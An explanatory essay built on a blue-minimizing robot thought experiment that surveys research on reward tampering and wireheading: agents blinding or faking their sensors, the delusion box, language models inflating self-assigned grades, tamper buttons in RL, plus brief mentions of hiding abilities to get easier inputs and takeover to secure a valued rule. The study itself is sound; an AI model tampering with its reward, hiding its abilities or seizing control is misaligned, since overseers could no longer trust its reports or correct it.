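So far, each robot chooses an action by working out what will follow from it. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* contrasts this with agents that value the *decide* map itself, which it calls structural agents. A structural agent compares whole rules for turning internal states into actions, picks the one it ranks highest, and then does what that rule prescribes. In the post's notation, if C is the rest of the model, the agent implements

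decide* = argmax U(C + decide)

where the maximum is over all the rules it could have.

The robot has two internal states, blue and no blue, and two actions, firing and not firing, so it has only four rules to compare: always fire, never fire, fire only at blue, and fire only when there is no blue. Suppose it ranks "fire only at blue" highest. In front of the mirror, it is in the blue state, so it fires. It doesn't need to predict what the beam will hit, because that doesn't affect which rule it prefers.

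The post shows that such an agent behaves exactly like a myopic one whose utility is 1 when its action matches decide*(i) and 0 otherwise. A robot that values the rule "fire only at blue" therefore acts like a myopic trier, although it chooses its actions differently. In the grey room, a patient trier would break its gun to keep the blue object in view, but the rule-follower would shoot the object.

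An agent that values following a rule can still care about what it sees. The post describes an agent that scores its rule by how closely the rule matches an ideal one on the inputs the agent is likely to get. This agent can raise its score by changing those inputs, for example by hiding its abilities so that people ask it only easy questions, which the post calls the input distribution problem. A robot whose program sometimes failed to send the command to shoot would have the same incentive. It would match the ideal rule perfectly in a grey room but not in a blue one, so it would score higher by staying where there was nothing to shoot. If its program never failed, it would gain nothing by moving, because it would match the ideal rule in both rooms.

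An agent could also value a rule but choose its actions by their consequences for that rule. The post predicts that such an agent, unless it is myopic, would take over the world to secure the structure it values. In front of the mirror, it would at least want to know whether the beam could reach its program.

### One failure now or several later

The post seems to leave open whether an agent that values an action wants to do more of it later. Its farsighted agents add up utility over time, which suggests that they would. But it also lists deontologists, people who judge actions by duties and prohibitions, as agents that assign utility to actions, and a person with a duty to keep promises doesn't usually make as many promises as possible in order to keep them.

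Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, discusses a contrast that Robert Nozick drew in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose that someone else will kill two innocent people unless you kill one. Under what Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", your goal is to minimise violations of rights, so you should kill the one. If rights are instead side constraints, they limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations, so you must not kill the one even though more people will die.

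The robot's preference can be read in two ways. The robot might have a duty to shoot whenever it sees blue, which applies to each sighting separately. Or it might have the goal of minimising how often it sees blue and fails to shoot. Holding fire at the mirror is one failure, while firing breaks the gun and leads to 4.5 later failures, after discounting. A robot with the goal holds fire, and is the same as the penalty robot from the last section. A robot with the duty fires, because it may not commit a failure now to prevent later ones, however many there are.

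The constraint is harder to defend at the mirror than in Nozick's example. A person might refuse to kill one to prevent two killings because someone else would commit those two. The robot can't give this reason, because all the failures would be its own. If it cared only about its own record, it would hold fire once to avoid failing more often later. It should fire only if its duty is about the present act alone.

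To separate the robot's own record from the total for all robots, suppose the beam misses the robot and instead wrecks the guns of two other robots, each of which expects to see as much blue as the first. A robot that wants to minimize failures across all robots doesn't shoot, because shooting would cause nine later failures, after discounting, to prevent one. The penalty robot shoots, because shooting can only improve its own record. The robot with the side constraint also shoots.

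A robot with such a duty can still be patient. If it can fire at either the ceiling or the mirror, both shots fulfil the duty. A robot that also wants to shoot as much blue as possible later picks the ceiling and keeps its gun, while a myopic robot has no preference between the two targets. Both robots have to fire at the mirror only if there is no other target.

The later cases may also not be failures at all. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. On this principle, the robot's duty to shoot ends when its gun breaks. It then has no later failures to avoid, so even the failure-minimiser scores one point better by firing. The calculation for the penalty robot assumed that seeing blue without a gun is still bad. This is reasonable if missing a blue cell lets a cancer spread, but less so if the only bad thing was neglecting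 a duty.

### Counting the shot as part of the outcome

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two kinds of outcome, which helps to describe how these robots' preferences differ. A culmination outcome is the final state of affairs, regardless of how it came about. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process, such as what someone chose and who chose it. According to Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the act of choosing matters to a maximiser partly because preferences may depend on the choice process, including who is choosing.

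Suppose in one case the robot fires at the mirror and wrecks its gun, and in another it holds fire and a technician smashes the gun with a hammer. Both cases end with a broken gun, a working camera and an undamaged mirror, so their culmination outcomes are the same. A robot that values only culmination outcomes has no reason to prefer the first case to the second. The comprehensive outcomes differ, because only the first includes the robot seeing blue and shooting. The preference from the thread makes sense only if the robot cares about comprehensive outcomes.

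Including the shot in the outcome allows the robot to value it, but doesn't determine how the robot should trade one shot against another, so it doesn't settle whether to fire. "One shot now and none later" and "no shot now and several later" are both comprehensive outcomes. With N at 4.5, the robot with the duty prefers the first and the shooter prefers the second.

Sen's other reason is that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. The robot at the mirror is in this position, because if it spends the step deliberating, it sees blue and doesn't shoot, just as if it had decided to hold fire.

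The robot may also never be able to finish ranking its options, because the preference from the thread doesn't determine how one shot now compares with several later. Brown explains how someone can still choose well with an incomplete ranking. An option is greatest if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. Brown imagines promising to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Great Britain and taking them to Salisbury Cathedral. The visitor can complain if Stonehenge is more impressive. If the two can't be compared, the cathedral is maximal but not greatest, and the visitor has no complaint. For a robot with only the thread's preference, firing and holding fire are both maximal, so it could do either without going against that preference.

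### Turning the duty into a ranking

Some philosophers think that duties and goals differ less deeply than they seem to, because one can restate a duty as a goal. This is called consequentialising, after consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its outcome is best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to consequentialise a theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same, or nearly the same, verdicts on acts in every possible world. Brown quotes a simple recipe from the philosopher James Dreier, which is to count whatever is relevant about an act under the theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Brown lists Douglas Portmore among the others who claim that this works for every, or nearly every, moral theory.

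The recipe gives the wrong answer when applied directly to the robot. If the duty is to shoot whenever it sees blue, then each failure to shoot is a bad consequence. For an absolute duty, Dreier gives such consequences priority over all other benefits, however small the failure and however large the benefits. But at the mirror the robot must choose between one failure now and several later, and giving failures absolute priority still means having as few as possible. The robot therefore holds fire, which makes it the penalty robot instead of the robot with the side constraint.

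This is why consequentialisers often make value relative, which *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes as allowing value to differ between agents and between times. An absolute rule against lying then becomes, roughly, a ranking on which each agent gives infinite disvalue to their own lies. The robot's ranking has to be relative to time as well as to the agent, because all the failures at the mirror are its own. At each step, the robot then gives priority to what it does at that step.

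A two-stage ranking does this. The robot ranks every history in which it fails to shoot at the present step below every history in which it doesn't. It compares later shots, discounted as usual, only to break ties. When it faces the mirror, it fires. If it can also fire at the ceiling, the two shots tie at the first stage, and it picks the ceiling because it keeps its gun and can shoot again later. These are the choices the side constraint requires, and the robot makes them by ranking histories.

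For this to work, "the present step" must change as time passes. Twitch-bot's utility function rewards twitching only at time 0, so if time 0 were a fixed date, it would gain nothing from twitching at any later step. To give it the same interest in twitching every time it chooses, we have to reset time 0 to the current step each time.

Restarting the clock can lead the two-stage robot to lock its own trigger. Suppose it sees no blue now but knows that the mirror will appear at the next step, and that it can lock its trigger for that step. No duty applies yet, so it compares later shots. With one point for each shot, firing at the mirror is worth 0.9 now and keeping the gun is worth 0.9 × 4.5, or 4.05, so it locks the trigger. At the next step, it sees the mirror and would fire if it could. The shooter never needs the lock, because with a constant discount factor, the later shots are worth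 4.5 times as much as the shot at the mirror, both before the mirror appears and afterwards. A purely myopic robot wouldn't use the lock either, since it gives no weight to the next step.

### Brown's limits

Brown argues that some theories cannot be treated this way. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that the right acts are always those that lead to the highest-ranked world available. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions, each of which is relevant to the mirror.

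*Agent neutrality* requires that the worlds it is right to choose don't depend on who is choosing. A side constraint breaks this condition. If only you violate a right in one world and only I violate one in another, the constraint requires us to choose different worlds. Brown's condition is about different people, but the trigger lock shows that the same thing can happen to one robot at different times. Given a history in which it fires at the mirror and one in which it doesn't, the robot chooses one before the mirror appears and the other once it is there.

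Consequentialisers can reply that everyone does have the same aim in a sense, just as two runners in a race both aim to win, though only one can. To represent this, Brown ranks pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds alone. But this ranking also compares, for example, my place in one world with your place in another, and nobody ever has to choose between those. Changing these comparisons doesn't change the theory's verdicts, so many rankings fit the theory equally well and none of them is *the* good. Brown concludes that there is a different thing for each person to maximise. By the same reasoning, the two-stage robot has a different thing to maximise at each step.

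Brown's second condition, *no moral dilemmas*, requires that there always be at least one right act. Suppose the robot has an absolute duty to shoot that doesn't lapse when the gun breaks. If blue comes into view after that, everything the robot can do is wrong. No ranking can reproduce this verdict, because options that are all equally bad are also tied for best, so consequentialism permits all of them. The robot would avoid the dilemma if its duty were only to try, because it can always send the command to shoot.

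*Dominance* requires that if one option is right and another wrong when both are available, the second can't be right in any other situation where the first is still available. Theories that count any good enough option as right can violate this. For example, a robot might get a point for each shot and accept any option worth at least 80% of the best one. It can fire at the ceiling, worth 5.5 in total, or hold fire, worth 4.5. Holding fire is acceptable, since 80% of 5.5 is 4.4. If there is also a door to a room with slightly more blue in it, firing at the ceiling and going through the door is worth 6, so the minimum rises to 4.8. Firing at the ceiling and staying is still acceptable, but holding fire no longer is, although neither option has changed. The robot wouldn't fire at the mirror in either situation, because that is worth only 1.

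Brown thinks these limits are good for consequentialism, because a theory that could imitate every other would have no content of its own. His opponents could answer that requiring exactly one ranking is too strict. Daily Nous' *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* defines consequentialism more loosely, as a view that tells agents how to rank the worlds they could bring about and then directs them to bring about the highest. The two-stage robot fits that description. However, *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard theories such as Kant's ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics can't be consequentialised.

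The translation succeeds in one important respect, because it yields a ranking on which even a patient robot fires at the mirror. To do so, the ranking must give the present shot a priority that it gives to no later shot. That is different from wanting many shots. Suppose a robot is in a grey corridor, and a door opens into a room full of harmless blue objects. A robot that wanted to shoot blue as often as possible would go in, but one with only the duty would have no reason to, since it isn't failing to shoot anything in the corridor.

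## When would the robot blind or deceive its own camera?

Some readers of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* tried to defend the idea that the robot has a goal by using perceptual control theory, which holds that living things act to keep their perceptions close to a set level. One of them suggested that the robot's goal is to minimise its perception of blue. Alexander replied that a robot with that goal would fire its laser once, at its own camera, and then stay still until someone turned it off. The robot in the story keeps shooting at blue objects, so he didn't think it had this goal either.

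The reader answered that many human goals would also be easier to meet this way, and that a system can have a goal without pursuing it efficiently. Another commenter said that if someone puts a candle next to a thermostat, the sensor stays at the temperature on the dial while the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two rise and fall together. A robot that cares about what its camera shows has the same weakness, but unlike the thermostat, a clever robot could deliberately interfere with its own sensor.

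### One shot at the camera

Suppose a robot loses 1 at every step when its camera reports blue, whether or not it fires, and loses nothing otherwise. This perception-minimiser is the blue-seer from the last section with the sign reversed. With a discount factor of 0.9 and blue at half of all steps, it expects to lose 4.5 over the steps ahead. If a dead camera counts as reporting no blue, a shot that burns out the camera prevents all of that loss and so is worth 4.5 to the robot.

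Shooting blue objects can't do better than destroying the camera, because destroying an object prevents only sightings of that object, while destroying the camera prevents all sightings. The camera and the laser share a turret, so the robot would probably need a mirror to hit its own lens, and it could use the blue-tinted one.

Alexander's "exactly once" depends on the damage being permanent. If a technician fits a new camera after five steps, the first shot saves the robot only about 1.8 units of utility, and it has the same reason to shoot the new camera. The robot also wouldn't necessarily stay still once permanently blind, because nothing it does then changes its utility.

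The result also depends on what a dead camera sends to the program. Many televisions show a plain blue screen when they lose their signal. If the robot's dead camera did the same, the robot would lose 1 at every step, or 9 in total, which is much worse than leaving the camera alone. Covering the lens with something black is therefore safer than disabling the camera.

### Painting the lens

A robot that wants to see blue has the opposite incentive. It can make its camera report blue at every step by painting the lens. (For Alexander's program, paint might not be enough. The program checks whether the blue number passes a threshold, and a blue filter only removes red and green light. A small blue lamp in front of the lens would work better. So would a white one, since white light also has a high blue number, as one commenter pointed out.)

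The table gives the value of all later steps under each treatment of the lens, with the same discount factor and frequency of blue. The values are for a robot that has a working gun and fires it whenever its camera reports blue. The last column shows what changes if the gun is broken.

| Robot | Clear lens | Blacked-out lens | Blue lens | Choice with a working gun | Choice with a broken gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
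| Perception-minimiser | −4.5 | 0 | −9 | Black | Black |
| Blue-seer | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | Blue | Blue |
| Bonus robot | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | Blue | Indifferent |
| Penalty robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | Black |
| Robot that likes blue only when it can shoot | 4.5 | 0 | 9 | Blue | Black |

With a and c as before, painting the lens blue changes the value of the later steps by

(γ/(1−γ)) × (1−p) × (a − c)

and blacking it out changes it by

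(γ/(1−γ)) × p × (c − a)

If the gun is broken, b replaces a. How often blue appears affects how much the robot gains, but its choice of colour depends only on whether it prefers seeing blue to not seeing it.

The bonus robot held fire at the mirror to protect its gun and camera for later use. If it can reach a pot of blue paint, it will still protect the gun, but it no longer needs a target. It paints its lens and then fires at every step, at whatever is in front of it. This fully satisfies the preference from the thread, since the robot always sees blue and always shoots.

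The blue-destroyer scores only when its shot destroys a blue object, so neither coating helps it. It can't find its targets through a black lens, and it can't tell them from the wall through a blue one.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives a general model of an agent that can tamper with its own senses. The model starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. AIXI gives a starting probability to every program that could be producing its observations, then discards the programs that contradict what it sees.

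Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation, which passes through the box before it reaches the agent. The box applies a function d from observations to observations:

d: O → O

At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the function that the box will apply. At first, the box applies the identity function, which leaves every observation unchanged.

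The robot has only two observations, so its box could apply four functions. It could leave both reports unchanged, always report blue, always report no blue, or swap them. The painted lens and the blacked-out lens apply the two constant functions. Alexander's colour-inverting lens is close to the swap, although he had someone else put it on the camera.

The box stands for any shortcut that lets an agent alter its own input. Ring and Orseau compare it with a more familiar design mistake, in which someone who wants a robot to explore rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns to do both by turning in circles.

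### What four agents do with the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn in the same way but have different utility functions. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", because not all of the arguments are full proofs.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of steps. It programs the box to replace the reward with 1. It can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it doesn't have to blind itself. Ring and Orseau compare the agent to a drug user who can still reason and take in information about the world.

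A goal-seeking agent gets a value of 1 for reaching its goal, which it can do only once, and each step of delay halves that value. It judges success only by its observations, so it can program the box to produce the shortest sequence that counts as success. Suppose the robot's goal is to see something blue and then a clear view. It can fake this in two observations, while finding and destroying a real blue object takes ten steps. Ring and Orseau's argument implies that the robot will use the box if it believes the probability that the box exists is above 2² ÷ 2¹⁰, or 1 in 256.

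A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It will make mistakes while it learns how its environment works, and it should expect more of them in a more complex environment. Roughly, each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities. If the true environment had a starting probability of one in a million, the agent might make about 20 mistakes before identifying it. But if all the environments with a delusion box had a combined starting probability of 1 in 32, the agent could be confident after about five mistakes that it has a box. It would then program the box to show something predictable. For a prediction-seeking robot, a black lens would work as well as a blue one, because both make the camera's view predictable.

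The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some point in the future. The box is of little use to it, because an agent learns nothing about the world from pictures it chose itself. With the same figures, an agent that always used the box couldn't rule out any of the environments that contain one, and these have a combined probability of 1 in 32. By looking at the inner environment instead, the agent can reduce the combined probability of the remaining environments towards one in a million. Ring and Orseau therefore say that the optimal version of this agent won't use the box consistently. It might still try the box occasionally.

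A robot that wants knowledge keeps its lens clean, but it has no special interest in blue or in shooting. Making a robot curious wouldn't be enough to get it to burn cancer cells. Ring and Orseau point out that the other three agents are, from their own perspective, doing their job when they use the box. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves because they have to replace what the environment sends them. In this version of the model, nothing can harm an agent while it isn't looking, but using the box becomes riskier when Ring and Orseau let the environment change the agent's code.

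### How sure must the robot be that the box exists?

An agent may not know whether it has a delusion box. Let P be the probability it assigns to having one, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has a box but doesn't use it. For the reinforcement-learning agent, Ring and Orseau compare the value of trying to use the box with the value of leaving it alone.

If the agent tries the box, it gets a reward of 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. The value of trying the box is therefore at least P.

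If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r̄ if the box exists. If it doesn't exist, the agent gets at most 1. The value of leaving it alone is therefore at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r̄)

The agent uses the box at the latest when P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r̄), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The bonus robot gets 1 at half of all steps, so r̄ is 0.5 and the threshold is two thirds. In a room where blue appears at nine out of ten steps, the threshold is about 91%. A robot that already gets nearly everything it wants needs to be more certain before it risks using the box. If r̄ is 1, the threshold is also 1, and the robot has nothing to gain from the box.

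These thresholds are higher than necessary because the argument assumes the worst about trying the box and the best about leaving it alone. Suppose instead that the robot expects the same average reward of 0.5 whether or not it has a box, and that it can find out in one step whether painting the lens works. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gains 5 if the paint works and loses 0.5 if it doesn't, so it should try the paint if P is above 1/11, or about 9%. With an average reward of 0.9, it gains 1 if the paint works and loses 0.9 if it doesn't, so the threshold is about 47%.

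These exact figures matter less than the agent's experience. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) restates the argument and notes that an agent that explores an environment with a delusion box can raise P as close to 1 as it likes. As long as its average reward is below 1, the agent will eventually pass any of these thresholds.

### Valuing the world behind the camera

Hibbard describes the delusion box as a formal version of wireheading. For an artificial agent, wireheading means getting a high reward by interfering with how the agent receives or measures it. The word comes from experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats neglected to eat while they activated a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

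Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent compute utility from the state of the world according to a model, rather than directly from its observations. The agent infers this model from its history of observations and actions. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He believed they were in the kitchen and, since he couldn't hear them, that they were resting. He cares about whether the dogs are happy, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would stop him from finding out how they are. He can still watch a film, because he knows it is make-believe and doesn't use it to update his beliefs about the dogs.

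Two small examples support the argument. One can be restated for the robot as follows. A blue lamp is on or off. It keeps the same state for four steps, and then chance decides its state for the next four. At each step, the robot guesses what the lamp will do next and gets 1 if it is right. With a clear lens, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the remaining one, so it averages

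(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875

If the robot feeds its camera a picture it chose itself, it can't tell what color the lamp is and scores 0.5 on average, so it should keep its lens clear. But if its score depended on whether its guess matched the camera's report, it could paint the lens blue, always guess blue and score 1 on average.

In the other example, the agent must match the position of a switch it can't see. This switch and two visible ones run through a repeating cycle of seven combinations, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. If the agent overrode its observations, it could work out the hidden switch's position for a while from what it last saw, but the disturbances would soon make its estimate unreliable. Hibbard proves that the agent won't choose to override its observations.

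The agent first has to learn that a world exists behind its observations, which it can do by overriding them for a few steps and then stopping. The cycle has usually reached the point it would have reached without the override, so something outside the agent's observations must have kept it going. The robot could learn the same thing by covering its lens, uncovering it and finding the blue object still there.

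### What if the model is wrong?

Readers of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* discussed a robot that represents the world as a grid of coloured cells and dislikes blue ones. One pointed out that the robot could reduce the blue in its grid by using its laser or by altering its camera. Both would be equally good to the robot unless its utility function required the grid to match reality.

Hibbard's agent avoids blinding or deceiving its camera because it judges the future by its present model. If the grid robot judges the future by what its grid will contain then, it blacks out its lens, because that grid will contain no blue. If it judges by how much blue its present grid predicts for the world, blacking out the lens doesn't help. Suppose it loses 1 for every step at which a blue object is still in the room after its shot. With a clear lens, it destroys each object as it appears and loses nothing.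 With a black lens, it still expects an object at half of all steps but can't shoot any of them, so it expects to lose 4.5.

This also explains why Hibbard includes the agent's actions in the history as well as its observations. A robot that remembers painting its own lens knows that the blue it sees is paint. Without that record, it could mistake the paint for a very blue world. If someone else painted the lens while the robot was switched off, it would have to work out what had happened from its camera images alone.

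The robot also has to learn the right model. Even in Hibbard's small example, the disturbances might happen by chance whenever the agent takes a certain action, leading it to wrongly conclude that it causes them. The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent later matches to something in the model, but the description may match nothing. For the robot, "blue object" might or might not include a hologram, so a good model of how projectors work wouldn't settle whether the robot should shoot the projector.

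Even with an accurate model, the robot has a reason to protect its camera only while the camera is useful. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking. If the lamp switched on and off on a fixed schedule, the robot could learn the schedule and then let someone smash its camera. A robot that dislikes blue objects but has lost its only gun has no use for its camera either. It can't do anything about what it sees, so it expects to lose 4.5 with or without the camera.

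### Treating reward as evidence

Hibbard's approach requires someone to write the utility function. That might be possible for "destroy blue objects", but is much harder for a goal like making people happy. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for an agent that learns what to value from rewards but has no reason to tamper with them.

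In their model, a person or program with the true utility function u* observes the state of the world s and sends out an inner reward, u*(s). The agent sees only

r = d_s(u*(s))

where d_s is the self-delusion function. If the reward sensor works properly, d_s leaves the reward as it is. If the agent has rigged the sensor to report 1 all the time, d_s turns every reward into 1. Ring and Orseau's box can alter the whole observation, but this function alters only the reward, so the agent's view of the world can stay clear.

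An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise its reward r, so it rigs the sensor. Everitt and Hutter connect this with another of Robert Nozick's thought experiments, the experience machine, which would give you the most pleasant delusions but leave you useless to the real world. The reinforcement-learning agent would get into the machine, but an agent that values states of the world, like Hibbard's, wouldn't.

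Their own agent treats the reward as evidence about which utility function is the true one. This alone doesn't stop the agent from deceiving its sensor, because it can fake the evidence. In their example, a chess-playing agent can bring about either a neutral position, worth 0, or a lost one. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that losing is worth +1. If it lost on purpose and rigged its sensor to report a reward of 1, it would conclude that losing is good, because only the second hypothesis fits that reward. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

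Everitt and Hutter block the plan by restricting which actions the agent may take. The agent has two ways of predicting the reward in a state. One, B(r | s), is the probability that its sensor will report r. The other, C(r | s), is the probability that the true utility function gives that state a value of r, according to the agent's present beliefs. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every possible reward,

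B(r | s) = C(r | s)

With a rigged sensor, the chess agent is certain that it will see a reward of 1 after losing, but it thinks there is only a one-third chance that losing is really worth 1. Because these probabilities differ, the agent can't choose that plan. Losing is now worth (2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position.

The restriction still lets the agent learn. Everitt and Hutter compare it to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there's milk inside, but seeing the milk should. The restriction forbids actions like looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

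They prove that, with this restriction, the value of an action a comes down to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where the sum runs over states and possible utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The result depends on three assumptions. B and C must agree when the sensor works properly. The agent must have at least one permitted action. And the sensor must not give false rewards unless the agent deliberately tampers with it, because the agent could otherwise learn the wrong utility function. The proof also covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work.

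The test can't detect every fault either. If every candidate utility function gives a state the value 0, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in that state. Everitt and Hutter accept that their agent could still end up with a faulty sensor by accident, but the agent has no incentive to cause the fault.

The paper also tested the idea in a toy world with 20 states, combining five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor. The sensor could work properly, reverse the sign of the reward, always report −3 or always report 3. The reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent was permitted to choose only states with a working sensor.

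None of this would stop the perception-minimiser from burning out its camera. Everitt and Hutter point out that some utility functions may directly endorse self-delusion, and one that assigns higher utility when the camera doesn't report blue is among them. The robot has no false beliefs after the shot. It knows that it is blind and may be surrounded by blue objects, but its camera no longer reports blue, which is what it wanted. Whether this counts as wireheading depends on whether its makers wanted fewer blue objects or fewer reports of them.

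### Language models that grade themselves

In these theoretical results, the agent works out that tampering is worthwhile. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested whether training could produce similar behavior in two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

Suppose that a tampering action is always available and always gives a reward of 1, and that honest work gives at most some lower amount r. An agent that is certain the delusion box exists is in this situation. They first proved that tampering is then better by at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. After a step of honest work, the best the agent can do is go back to tampering, so it never recovers the reward it gave up. If honest work gives a reward of 0.2, the agent loses 0.8 in reward for each step of it.

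In the experiment, the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Africa and Ting trained them under three conditions:

- Control: the reward was an external score for the answer.
- Honest: the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external score.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade was the reward.

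Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The last two conditions used the same self-grading prompt, so Africa and Ting could separate the effect of controlling the reward from the effect of being asked for a grade.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With external scoring, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where the grade had no effect on the reward. So only about 0.37 of the Selfgrade inflation, less than half, can be attributed to the reward. Part of that 0.37 may come from worse summaries, because inflation also rises when accuracy falls.

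The effect was smaller on clearer tasks, with inflation of only about 0.20 for the film reviews. Mistral reached 0.75 accuracy on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can do the task and tamper with the reward at the same time.

Giving yourself full marks resembles what Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent does with the box, in that it changes only the reward. The model can still read the article it has to summarise, just as the robot would still see the room clearly if it could write its own score. The robot with a painted lens, by contrast, has to give up information to get its reward. The experiment doesn't show that the models planned any deception. Training strengthened whatever led to a higher reward, including giving themselves high grades.

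### A button that relieves every need

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) studies a case in which an agent earns less reward if it gives up on its task to tamper. The agent moves around a small simulated grid. In the main task, DoorKey, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, and it earns more reward for finishing sooner.

The agent also has three artificial needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The sum of their squares is the agent's drive, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. When the drive falls, the agent gets a reward equal to the fall, and when it rises, the agent gets a penalty equal to the rise. The agent therefore gains nothing by letting its needs build up and then relieving them, and it can earn at most 0.75 from them in one attempt at the task.

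In some runs, Metoyer gave the agent a tamper action that set all three needs to zero. The agents learned by PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. With the tamper action available, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with different random seeds. Without it, they solved the task in 71 of 80 runs with the same seeds. In a second task, with a key, a locked door and a ball, agents succeeded in none of 20 runs with the tamper action and all 20 without it.

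The tamper action wasn't valuable enough to explain this. After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and calculated that an agent could always earn more than 0.75 by solving the task. In DoorKey with the tamper action, the best solutions Metoyer tried were to use that action once or twice and then go to the goal, which earned at least 1.462 in every layout. The trained agents earned only about 0.7.

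The agents' choices remained close to random, so they hadn't learned to tamper efficiently either. Depending on the settings, they pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on about 14%. Metoyer concludes only that the algorithm failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper.

A small penalty for pressing the button greatly increased how often agents solved the task. In one group of 20 runs, only 1 succeeded with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Of 20 agents with no needs, 11 solved the task, so having needs they could reset without a penalty was worse than having none.

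The button is a poor model of painting over the camera lens, because it resets the needs that determine the reward but doesn't change which part of the grid the agent sees. The robot's equivalent would be resetting to zero a running count of the blue things it had failed to shoot, with the lens still clear.

Damage to a camera is also harder to undo. An agent that presses the button at random about 91 times in 640 steps can still go to the goal afterwards. If one of the robot's seven actions burned out its camera, and the robot learned by trying actions at random, it would have only a 21% chance of still being able to see after ten steps. A penalty would teach the robot not to shoot its camera, but only if someone kept replacing the camera.

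## Would the robot let its program be damaged or ended?

The last objection in the 2011 thread was that the robot wouldn't mind damaging its own program so badly that it no longer even tried to shoot at blue. The trier values sending the command to fire, which it can still do without a gun. Losing its program is more serious, because the program sends the commands.

### A shot that stops the trying

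Suppose the beam erases the instruction to fire but leaves the camera working. The trier would still see blue but would no longer send the command, so it faces the same calculation as the shooter did when only its gun was at risk. It should therefore protect its program whenever an equally farsighted shooter would protect its gun. With the usual numbers, firing would gain the trier one attempt now and lose it 4.5 later, so it should hold fire.

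A myopic trier fires, just as the program in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* would. The objection therefore only rules out a farsighted preference for trying.

The beam could also end the program. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes a terminal state as one where an agent's sensors, actuators and policy (its rule for choosing actions) no longer work. Someone outside might repair the agent, but from its own perspective it can no longer act or recover. The earlier calculations counted a destroyed robot as seeing no blue. If the program has ended, it has no later observations to score, so the robot needs some other way to value that outcome.

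### Death as zero reward

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter found that AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, already assigns a value to its own end. AIXI predicts its next percept, an observation together with a reward, by combining the predictions of many programs. Some of those programs stop producing output, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance, so AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 45% to blue and 45% to no blue, leaving 10% unassigned.

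Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the probability that the agent dies. An agent in this model is a rule that picks an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, it can't act again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly assigns missing probability to an extra symbol outside the usual alphabet.

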